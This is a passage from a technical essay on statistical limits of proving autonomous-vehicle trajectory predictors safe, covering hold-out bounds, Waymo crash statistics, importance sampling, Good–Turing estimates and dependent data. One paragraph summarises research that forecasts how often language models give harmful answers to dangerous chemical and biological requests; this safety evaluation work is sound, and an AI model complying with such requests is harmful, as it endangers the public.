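Cheng and colleagues used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories and split these into a training set and a test set. For each test trajectory, they looked for training trajectories that began with similar traffic around the vehicle and stayed within two feet of the test vehicle's path for the first two seconds. They fitted a model to how those trajectories continued, then checked whether the test vehicle stayed inside the region the model gave for a chosen miss rate.

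The test covered only the next two seconds, because a real car would have a new plan by then, and it gave every model the lane the vehicle was heading for. Both conditions made the task easier, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to do better on the road.

Many of the surveyed methods assume that deviations from the expected path follow a normal distribution. On highD, this assumption worked for miss rates down to about 1%. Below that, predicted rates differed greatly from actual rates, even with mixtures of up to four normal distributions. The predicted regions were also impractically large. At five standard deviations, a level meant for miss rates below 10⁻⁶, they extended into the neighbouring lanes because drivers occasionally swerve.

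A larger sample does not correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution. Cheng and colleagues also simulated 10,000 points from a normal distribution with uneven noise added. At low miss rates, the best-fitting normal model had about ten times as many misses as it predicted, and more training data did not improve this.

*Quantile regression* makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a miss rate ε, Cheng and colleagues took the smallest convex tube that contained a share 1 − ε of the matching trajectories. This method beat the normal model at miss rates above 10% but deteriorated quickly at lower rates, because hardly any recorded trajectories then lie outside the tube to help locate its edge.

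They then varied the amount of training data and recorded the lowest miss rate at which predicted and observed rates agreed within a fixed factor. That rate was inversely proportional to the amount of data, with an r² of about 0.995 (1 is a perfect fit), and the same held on different motorways. If this relationship holds down to a miss rate of 10⁻⁸, predicting a rate that low equally well would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and lorries in the United States together covered about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

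An ordinary hold-out test needs much less data. With δ = 0.01 and no misses, limiting the miss probability to 10⁻⁸ takes about 460 million independent ten-second cases, or 128 million kilometres at 100 km/h. Both requirements grow as 1/ε, but they differ by a factor of roughly 10,000 because the hold-out test limits only one average over all traffic, while Cheng and colleagues fit a separate region to each set of matching scenarios. Their approach is closer to conditional coverage, but each region has to come from the few recordings that match. Before running the hold-out test, engineers also need a predictor that can handle 460 million cases without a miss.

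### Does every method need 1/ε cases?

Cheng and colleagues claim that no alternative method can scale better. Any method that bounds trajectories, they argue, has to sort them into those inside the bounds and those outside, which makes it a classifier. For classifiers there is a lower limit on the sample size, which Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989. To learn any rule from a class of VC dimension d, with an error rate of at most ε and confidence 1 − δ, whatever the distribution, a method needs a sample of at least the order of

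$$\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta+\frac d\varepsilon.$$

Cheng and colleagues use the same symbol for ε and δ, so their first term becomes (1/ε) ln(1/ε), which grows faster than 1/ε. They explain the straight line in their data by supposing that the second term dominates, but this assumption is unnecessary if δ is fixed. With δ = 0.01, the first term is 4.6/ε, so both terms grow in proportion to 1/ε.

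The first term arises for the same reason as in the hold-out bound, because with fewer cases a bad classifier could too easily look perfect. The second comes from a distribution built to be difficult. Let one common case have probability 1 − 8ε, and let d − 1 rare cases share the remaining 8ε equally. After (d − 1)/(32ε) draws, the sample contains at most a quarter of the rare cases on average. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct label of each rare case. The learner can then only guess the labels of the unseen ones, and on average it gets half of them wrong. Its expected error is at least 8ε × ¾ × ½ = 3ε, three times the target.

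This limit is a worst case over distributions and over the rules to be learned, and real traffic may be easier to learn from. The limit also assumes that the learner has to find the correct boundary. A predictor that rules out only physically impossible events has a miss rate of zero without any data.

The right assumption about the tail can greatly reduce the data required. If deviations were normally distributed, 10,000 cases would be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million deviation to within about 25%. Counting such deviations directly would take 1.6 billion cases for the same precision. In Cheng and colleagues' simulation with exactly normal data, the normal model worked well after 10,000 points. It failed on highD, and we cannot tell from a sample of 10,000 whether the model is accurate at probabilities near 10⁻⁸. So the claim that nothing scales better than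 1/ε holds only for methods that assume nothing about the distribution.

### Counting crashes instead of misses

Whole-vehicle testing counts harm directly, so it doesn't require deciding which misses matter. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety this way. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about 1.1 billion ten-second periods, so even a violation rate of 10⁻⁸ per period would allow about eleven violations for every death.

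Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock used the clean-test formula. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human one, a fleet needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

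*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from several organisations, including Kalra and Paddock's employer RAND, for relying on the normal approximation when crashes are few. The criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. The exact calculation also works for small numbers of deaths. The required distance is 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two, and 1.56 billion with ten.

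Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, within 2% of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But those miles included at least one death. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

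Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. A reader can recover approximate counts from its published rates and differences, and the binomial calculation then gives an upper limit on Waymo's true rate. The last column below expresses this limit as a share of the human rate, treating the human rate as exactly known. For deaths, the human rate is the national rate from 2013, which includes motorways.

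| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | 95% upper limit, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 13% |
| Death | at least 1 | 3 | at least 160% |

Sampling error can therefore no longer explain the difference in serious injuries, but the data cannot yet show that deaths are rarer than with human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that Waymo has driven too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately. If there has been only one death and no other follows, 435 million miles would be enough to show that deaths are rarer, and the fleet will reach that total in about ten months at its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter.

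Small numbers also make results for single cities less reliable. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles without any. Human drivers would have averaged about two over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The figure is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the driverless crash rate was 4% higher than the rate for human drivers, but the sample there was small.

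The confidence limits don't account for weaknesses in the comparison with human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and it concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to using the average human driver as a standard because that average includes old cars and distracted people. It also reports a warning by Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that aggregate dashboards can understate the importance of unusual cases. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes does vary by type, at 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

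The binomial calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Driving software changes over the years, so the limits apply to the average over all versions that drove those miles, not to the version on the road today. The evidence came only after the cars had started carrying passengers. Waymo describes these data as a retrospective check and says it uses other methods to decide whether software is ready.

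### Getting below 1/n

Engineers who need a limit on the failure rate before release, or one far below 1/n, have to supplement the count of failures with something else. Every known way of doing this uses an assumption in place of the missing data.

One way to learn about events too rare to appear in a sample is to record how close each sampled case came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models, which may answer millions of times as many questions in use as in testing. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. The researchers therefore measured the probability p of a harmful answer to each question, rather than recording only whether the model refused once.

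Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel for the score −ln(−ln p), fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the fit. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, the assumption amounts to a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

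with c and α taken from the fit. Suppose one question in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third with each factor of ten in n. The forecast is 0.2% for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although nobody has yet seen a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100 to 1,000 test questions and up to 90,000 new ones. Their forecast of the worst question's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often p would exceed a threshold that hardly any test question had reached. With 1,000 test questions,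 their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of about 10,000.

A factor of six is good for a forecast of something unseen, but it is not a bound and has no δ. The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude and did not test a change in the source of the questions. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so another set of test questions can give a noticeably different one.

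For the motorway predictor, the counterpart of p could be the network's output for the movement the driver made, or the smallest gap between two vehicles. The extension works only if the rare events are more extreme versions of the recorded ones. Driving the wrong way is not an extreme form of lane changing, so a distribution fitted to lane changes cannot forecast it.

*Importance sampling* makes rare events common in simulation and corrects for it afterwards. The engineers draw scenarios from a distribution Q that contains many dangerous ones, and weight each result by how much more or less likely the scenario is under the real distribution D:

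$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell(x_i)$ is 1 if the car crashes in scenario $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop in one scenario in a million, the car crashes in one of a hundred such stops, and it never crashes otherwise. The crash rate is 10⁻⁸, and ordinary simulation needs ten billion runs to produce 100 crashes. If half the simulated scenarios contain an emergency stop, 20,000 runs are enough, and each crash counts with a weight of two in a million. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to provoke dangerous situations in this way and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

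However, the weights require D, which the recordings cannot supply for rare events. If emergency stops are ten times as common as assumed, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, however many runs there are. The simulated drivers and car must also behave like real ones in the situations that hardly anyone has recorded. If Q leaves out a situation in which the car crashes, the estimate leaves it out too, usually with no sign of the omission in the results.

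Prior evidence can also stand in for miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, makes this case against Kalra and Paddock. Nobody develops a car without precautions that give some confidence before the first drive, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds. *Conservative Bayesian inference* answers it without a full prior distribution. Suppose the engineers are confident with probability θ, from design reviews and simulations, that the death rate is at most some low value $p_0$. They want to claim that it is at most b, which is higher. Of all the priors that fit this one statement, the least favourable puts probability θ on exactly $p_0$ and the rest just above b. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

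$$\frac{\theta e^{-np_0}}{\theta e^{-np_0}+(1-\theta)e^{-nb}}.$$

Let b be the human rate and $p_0$ a tenth of it. With θ = 0.9, 76 million miles without a death bring the confidence to 95%, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ = 0.5 it takes 300 million, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the driving required. If the prior evidence supports only the claim itself, so that $p_0$ equals b, the formula gives a confidence of θ for every n, and in the worst case no amount of driving raises it. After a death, the engineers need a further assumption, because the least favourable prior would otherwise assign probability θ to the car never killing anyone, which the death has ruled out.

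Estimates based on redundancy assume that failures are independent. Cheng and colleagues give the example of two sensors, a laser scanner and a pair of cameras, that each misplace an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in 100 million cases. If the cameras fail in a tenth of the cases in which the laser scanner fails, both fail together once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often.

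To check this from data, engineers would have to collect cases in which the laser failed and count how often the cameras failed as well. Showing with 99% confidence that this happens at most once in 10,000 such cases takes about 46,000 laser failures and hence 460 million cases in total, exactly as many as testing the pair directly. The saving comes entirely from assuming independence. Cheng and colleagues think the assumption may be fair for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two networks trained on the same recordings have both learned that drivers rarely swerve, and an unannounced swerve will probably surprise both. (Cheng and colleagues would rather rely on rules of behaviour that drivers must obey.)

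### Kinds of scenario that nobody recorded

The rare events discussed so far were failures, which engineers can define in advance even if none has occurred. The recordings may also lack whole kinds of scenario, such as a horse on the carriageway or a lorry shedding its load, and no one can list all of these in advance. Engineers can still estimate how much of future traffic will consist of the missing kinds.

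Suppose engineers sort 10,000 independent ten-second clips of driving into kinds, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. If they remove one clip at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 9,999 is 60 in 10,000, because only those 60 clips are the sole examples of their kinds. The next clip the car meets is drawn in the same way as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 0.6%.

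This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In symbols, let kind i have probability $p_i$. The *missing mass* $M_n$ is the total probability of the kinds absent from a sample of n cases, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. A kind is absent with probability $(1-p_i)^n$ and occurs once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so

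$$\mathbb E[M_n]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n,\qquad \mathbb E\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}=\mathbb E[M_{n-1}].$$

On average, the estimate equals the missing mass of a sample with one case fewer, and it exceeds the missing mass of the full sample by at most 1/n. The estimate does not require knowing how many kinds there are or how probable each one is.

McAllester and Schapire gave the estimate a confidence bound in 2000. With confidence 1 − δ,

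$$M_n\le\frac{N_1}{n}+(2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the 10,000 clips and δ = 0.01, the second term is 10.9 percentage points and the limit is 11.5%, nearly twenty times the estimate. The square root makes the bound loose when the quantity being estimated is small, as it does in Hoeffding's inequality.

A hold-out test gives a better limit here too. The engineers split the clips at random, list the kinds in the first 5,000 and count how many of the other 5,000 clips belong to none of them. If there are 50, the exact binomial limit on the missing mass of the first half is 1.4%. The missing mass of all 10,000 clips cannot be larger, because adding clips to a sample never removes a kind from it.

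At 360 clips an hour, a missing mass of 0.6% means about two clips of an unrecorded kind every hour. Collecting more data may reduce the missing mass only slowly. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i², so that the tenth is a hundred times rarer than the first. The missing mass after 10,000 clips is then about 0.7%, close to the 0.6% in the example. It falls with the square root of the sample size, so a million clips would reduce it to 0.07%, and reaching 10⁻⁸ would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ clips.

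Good–Turing estimates only the total probability of the unseen kinds. The 0.6% could all be harmless, such as a vintage car in the next lane, or it could include the situations most likely to kill someone. A new kind also doesn't have to cause a miss. A network that has never seen a horse box may cope with one by treating it like any other slow vehicle.

A hold-out bound already covers the unseen kinds of case, because they occur in the hold-out cases at their natural frequency. If a predictor's miss rate on the same traffic is at most 0.048%, and the unseen kinds make up 0.6% of that traffic, then the predictor misses at most 8% of the cases in those kinds. The 8% limit applies to the average across the unseen kinds, so the miss rate in any one of them could be higher.

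### How complete is a catalogue of scenarios?

The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a kind. If every clip counts as its own kind because no two are identical, all 10,000 kinds occur once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If "driving" is the only kind, the estimate is zero. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as rain or a slip road, give at most 1,024 kinds, while twenty give up to about a million, and many more of those will occur only once. A team can therefore lower its estimate by merging rare kinds, without recording anything new. The estimate is meaningful for safety only if the engineers fix the definitions before counting, and if the scenarios within a kind are similar enough that success in some is evidence about the others.

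This matters for car makers who test automated driving against a catalogue of scenario types and want to know whether the catalogue is complete. Hauer and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this as the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many random coupons one must draw to own every type. If every kind has a probability of at least q, there are at most 1/q kinds, and a given kind is absent from n clips with probability at most $(1-q)^n$. By the union bound, the chance that any kind is absent is at most $e^{-qn}/q$. Setting this equal to δ gives

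$$n=\frac1q\ln\frac{1}{q\,\delta}.$$

With q = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.01, about 138,000 clips are enough to be 99% confident of having seen every kind. This conclusion is stronger than Good–Turing can give, but it depends on q, and the recordings give no lower limit on the probability of a kind that is not in them. For the motorway, where some situations occur once in a hundred million clips, the formula with q = 10⁻⁸ gives 2.3 billion clips.

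Later work has mostly measured how well a catalogue covers the data that engineers already have, which is easier. De Gelder and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, the recordings that Cheng and colleagues used. They found that the scenarios could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions, and left the completeness of the recordings to future research. A catalogue can therefore cover every moment in the recordings even when the Good–Turing estimate for those recordings is well above zero.

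## Is recorded traffic a representative sample?

Every bound so far assumes that the recorded cases and the future ones come from the same source. For Chen and colleagues, this means their 140,000 segments have to be a reasonable sample of how people drive. All of them come from 640 metres of one Los Angeles motorway, filmed for 45 minutes on a single morning in 2005, so despite their number they are a very small sample of roads, days and traffic conditions.

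### One morning on the Hollywood Freeway

The recordings belong to NGSIM, a US government programme that collected data for traffic simulations. Researchers mounted eight video cameras on a 36-storey building and filmed the southbound carriageway on 15 June 2005, from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. (Federal Highway Administration, *US Highway 101 Dataset*, 2007). The stretch has five through lanes and an extra lane that joins an on-ramp to an off-ramp. Software then calculated each vehicle's position for every tenth of a second. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) report 6,101 vehicles in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*.

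The 45 minutes cover the build-up of the morning rush hour and then full congestion. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, analysed these recordings and a similar set from the I-80 near San Francisco. No vehicle in either set averaged more than 75 km/h, despite a speed limit of 105 km/h. The paper's totals for distance and driving time give an overall average of 29 km/h. The bound on the motorway predictor's miss rate therefore applies to congested rush-hour traffic, and the sample gives no information about the miss rate for a car travelling at 110 km/h on an open road.

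The positions are also inaccurate. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of the accelerations in the US-101 and I-80 data were beyond ±3 m/s², and that speeds tended to cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) shows a US-101 driver who, according to the data, switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between vehicles and sudden sideways jumps in the NGSIM data.

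Smoothing removes some of this noise, but Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no cleaning of the published data could correct all the errors. Coifman and Li (2024) later returned to part of the I-80 video. They report in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* that neighbouring cameras' views overlapped slightly, which distorted speeds and accelerations wherever a vehicle passed from one view to the next. Their own tracking found 23% more vehicles than the original dataset contains.

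Such errors affect both the inputs and the labels of the motorway predictor. Chen and colleagues describe each movement by its deviation from a path at constant speed. An initial speed that is wrong by 0.35 m/s, half the distance between two of the preferred values, therefore shifts the end of a three-second movement by about a metre. If the software failed to track a neighbouring vehicle, the network receives the default values for an empty space.

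The bound can still be correct for new data with the same errors. But a car on the road measures its surroundings with its own cameras, radar or laser scanners, which make different errors from cameras on a tower block. The network's inputs would therefore differ even if drivers behaved exactly as they did in 2005.

### Other roads and hand-picked clips

More recent datasets are larger and more accurate. For highD, Krajewski and colleagues flew a drone beside German motorways and recorded 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so it probably did not influence them, whereas they might mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras. Lorries made up 23% of the vehicles, compared with 3% on the two NGSIM motorways, and there were 0.10 lane changes per vehicle, compared with 0.45. The average speed, based on the published totals, was about 101 km/h.

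These differences show that traffic on one motorway is a poor guide to traffic on another, and highD also has gaps. The researchers chose six sites around Cologne for their typical traffic density and number of lanes. They flew their drones only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the data contain no rain, fog or darkness.

Companies that develop automated cars can record in many more places, but they seldom publish a random selection of their recordings. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, contains about 103,000 clips of 20 seconds from six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) searched a much larger archive for interesting interactions, using criteria such as a lane change or two road users crossing paths within a short time. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2021) likewise selected the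 250,000 clips in *Argoverse 2* for interesting and challenging interactions.

Searching for interesting situations makes sense for training, because a random selection would consist mostly of uneventful driving. But a bound based on the resulting dataset applies to a different mix of situations from the one on the road. Suppose interesting situations make up 5% of driving but half of the dataset, and a predictor misses 1% of the time in those and 0.01% of the time otherwise. The miss rate is then 0.5% on the dataset and 0.06% on the road. The dataset overstates the miss rate here, but it would understate it if the search criteria overlooked the situations in which the predictor fails.

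The criteria also depend on what happened during the clip, so selection changes how often a movement follows a given scenario. If one driver in 100 changes lane in some scenario, and the search keeps every lane change but only a tenth of the other clips, lane changes make up about 9% of the selected clips. Engineers could correct for this by weighting the clips, as in importance sampling, if they know each clip's chance of selection and that chance is never zero.

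### Twenty-three segments from each vehicle

The bound requires independent cases, even if it is applied only to the same motorway in the same rush hour. The 140,000 segments come from 6,101 vehicles, or about 23 per vehicle. If a driver keeps drifting towards the edge of the lane, or the software mismeasures a lorry's length, the predictor may fail on several of that vehicle's segments for the same reason.

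Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard correction, the *design effect*, follows from the variance of an average. Suppose there are n cases in groups of m, each case has variance σ², and any two cases in a group have correlation ρ. The sum over one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. The average is therefore only as precise as one from

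$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that a second segment from a vehicle is a miss if the first one was.

The table below applies this to the 63,786 calibration cases, assuming they include all 23 segments from each vehicle. The last column shows the result of applying Chen and colleagues' theorem to the effective sample size at 99% confidence.

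| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,786 | 0.048% |
| 0.01 | 52,300 | 0.058% |
| 0.1 | 19,900 | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 5,300 | 0.57% |
| 1 | 2,800 | 1.1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the design effect describes the variance of averages, while the theorem depends on the tail of a binomial distribution. Two kinds of dependence with the same ρ can produce different tails. Only the first and last rows avoid this problem. With ρ = 1, all of a vehicle's segments succeed or fail together, so each vehicle counts as one case. If the vehicles are independent, engineers can get the limit in the last row without knowing ρ by calibrating on one randomly chosen segment per vehicle.

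Estimating ρ from the published experiment would be hard. At the measured miss rate of 0.016%, even all the segments that Chen and colleagues did not use for calibration would contain only about a dozen misses. They don't say how many vehicles the misses came from.

The vehicles aren't independent either. They all drove through the same traffic jam on the same morning, and a car that brakes hard can make a dozen others brake behind it. Even a very small correlation matters in a large sample. If the correlation ρ between any two segments from that morning were 0.001, the effective sample size would be about 985 and the limit about 3.1%. Adding segments from the same morning could never raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here. Estimating how much mornings differ from each other would also require recordings from at least two.

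### What a random split hides

A test on separate data can miss this problem. If engineers shuffle all the segments and then split them into calibration and test data, the order of the segments is meaningless, so the two sets are exchangeable whatever the segments look like. The conformal guarantee then holds for the test segments. Chen and colleagues measured miss rates below the bounds, but a test with this kind of split can produce that result even when the problem is present.

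If all 140,000 segments were copies of a single one, the predictor would miss none of the test segments after calibration, and the theorem would still give a limit of 0.048%. That limit would apply only to segments from that list.

Each vehicle contributes 23 segments, and 63,786 of the 140,000 segments are used for calibration. With a random split, almost every test segment therefore has at least one other segment from the same vehicle in the calibration set. The probability that a test segment has none is about one in 650,000.

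If engineers assign each vehicle entirely to the training set or the test set, the test measures performance on new drivers in the same traffic. Holding out whole days measures performance on new days on the same road, and holding out whole sites measures performance on new roads. The US-101 data allow only the first of these tests.

Prediction errors can be much larger at locations missing from the training recordings. In *On the Way to Reliable Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic* (2024), Rock, Bleher and colleagues trained networks on drone recordings of three German intersections, then tested them on other recordings of the same intersections and on a fourth intersection. At the known intersections, the predicted position five seconds ahead was off by 3.9 to 4.7 metres on average, depending on which inputs the network received. At the new one, it was off by 7.9 to 10.8 metres.

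They also compared four combinations of training settings for one of these networks. The combination with the smallest error at the known intersections, 3.9 metres, had the largest error at the new one, 12.5 metres. A team that chose settings by their error at the known intersections would therefore have picked the worst of the four for the new one. The comparison covers only one new intersection, which may have been harder to predict. The networks also predicted positions in global coordinates, so part of what they learned was probably the layout of the three training sites.

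A useful bound for new sites requires data from many sites. Suppose a predictor met its target at all six highD sites, and that these were a random selection of German motorway sites. If we treat each site as one case, the clean-test formula gives 99% confidence only that the predictor would miss its target at no more than 54% of German motorway sites. The 110,000 vehicles make the result for each site more precise, but they don't lower the 54% figure, which depends on the number of sites.

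### Bounds that allow for dependence

Statisticians have extended the bounds to dependent data by assuming that the dependence fades with time. The *β-mixing coefficient* β(a) measures how much the past still reveals about events at least a seconds later, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1. For a process that is also *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, K cases at intervals of at least a behave almost like K independent ones. The probability of any event differs by at most (K − 1)β(a). A predictor with a miss rate above ε therefore passes a test on these K cases with probability at most

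$$(1-\varepsilon)^K+(K-1)\,\beta(a).$$

In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) apply this idea to bounds computed from training data. They divide the sample into 2μ blocks of length a and treat alternate blocks as independent of one another. Their bound has the same form as the one for independent cases, but with μ in place of n and 2(μ − 1)β(a) subtracted from δ. Longer blocks reduce β(a), but there are fewer of them.

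The US-101 recordings are far too short for this. Vehicles stayed in view for about 70 seconds, so suppose engineers test one randomly chosen vehicle every 90 seconds, which gives 30 cases in 45 minutes. Even if β(90 seconds) were zero, a test with no misses would only limit the miss rate to 14% with 99% confidence. Any guarantee at that confidence would require β to be below about 0.00034, which is implausible when a traffic jam lasts all morning.

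Traffic that goes from flowing to congested in 45 minutes is not stationary. *Generalization Bounds for Non-Stationary Mixing Processes* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2017) drops the requirement of stationarity and adds a term called the *discrepancy*, which measures how far the expected loss under past conditions can differ from the expected loss in the period to be predicted. Engineers can estimate part of the discrepancy by comparing older data with the most recent data. The rest depends on how much the future differs from the most recent data, which engineers cannot learn from any recording.

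Conformal prediction can treat the vehicle as the unit. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-Free Inference with Hierarchical Data*, assume only that groups (here, vehicles) are exchangeable with each other and that cases (here, segments) are exchangeable within each group. With K recorded vehicles, each vehicle gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its segments. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new vehicle, whose score is set to infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − ε.

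The minimum of 1,999 calibration cases for a miss rate of 0.05% thus becomes 1,999 vehicles, and the US-101 recordings contain three times as many. But these vehicles are exchangeable with a future vehicle only if that vehicle joins the same traffic. If engineers treat each day as a group so that the guarantee covers new days, they need 1,999 days of recordings, or about five and a half years.

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary split conformal prediction still has coverage of at least 1 − ε minus a penalty when the data are not exchangeable. The penalty is small if the share of calibration cases below a threshold is close to the true probability of falling below it, and if the new case depends little on the training data. Stationary β-mixing processes meet both conditions given enough data. The method also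 performed well in experiments on real and synthetic data, including time series.

The penalty is added to the miss rate, so it matters most when the target is strict. A penalty of one percentage point raises a target miss rate of 10% to 11%, which is tolerable in many applications, but raises a target of 0.05% to 1.05%.

Engineers can partly check these assumptions by comparing the first and last hours of a recording, or by measuring how quickly the correlation between successive misses fades. *Estimating β-Mixing Coefficients* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) provides an estimator for β from a single long recording, but its theory already assumes that the process is stationary and mixing. A lack of visible correlation also doesn't prove independence, especially with only a dozen misses to examine.

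### Drivers react to the car

Even a perfect random sample of today's traffic would not show how drivers respond to a car that uses the predictor to choose its path. The recordings from 2005 show people responding to other people. When drivers respond to the car, its path partly determines the cases to which its predictor is applied.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*, in a paper of that name. They replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that arises when a predictor with parameters θ is in use. The hold-out test measures the miss rate under the old distribution $D_0$, the traffic without the car. What matters for safety is

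$$p(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\big(y\notin C_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $C_\theta(x)$ is the predicted set for scenario x.

Suppose the predictor marks a cut-in by a neighbouring driver as possible, and the automated car leaves a larger gap in response. The gap makes it easier to cut in, so more drivers will. If they respond to the gap as they would in front of any other car, the automated car meets large gaps more often, but drivers' behaviour in a given scenario has not changed. If they recognise the car as automated and cut in because they expect it to give way, that behaviour changes too. None of the network's 21 input features indicates that one of the vehicles is automated.

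A single automated car hardly changes traffic as a whole, but it is present in every scenario it encounters, and other drivers may respond to it. If just one driver in 1,000 responded with a movement that the predictor rules out, the miss rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, about twice the bound of 0.048%.

There is evidence that drivers behave differently near automated cars. *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which people followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) found the same in Waymo's recordings of real traffic, where drivers kept shorter time gaps behind Waymo's cars and varied their speed less.

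Drivers can differ in how they respond to an automated car. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers for *Field Experiments on Longitudinal Characteristics of Human Driver Behavior Following an Autonomous Vehicle*. When the drivers could recognise the automated car, some followed it more closely than they would a human-driven one, some kept further back and some followed both the same way. Their trust in the technology seemed to matter more than how the car drove. An average over all drivers could hide these opposite reactions, although both change the behaviour the predictor has to cover.

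These studies are about following distance, and none measured how often a predictor misses. For lane changes and merging, researchers can use newer recordings such as the Third Generation Simulation data, a successor to NGSIM. According to *Charging While Driving Lanes* (2025), these data come from helicopters and overpass cameras that filmed people driving among partly automated vehicles in Chicago and Washington.

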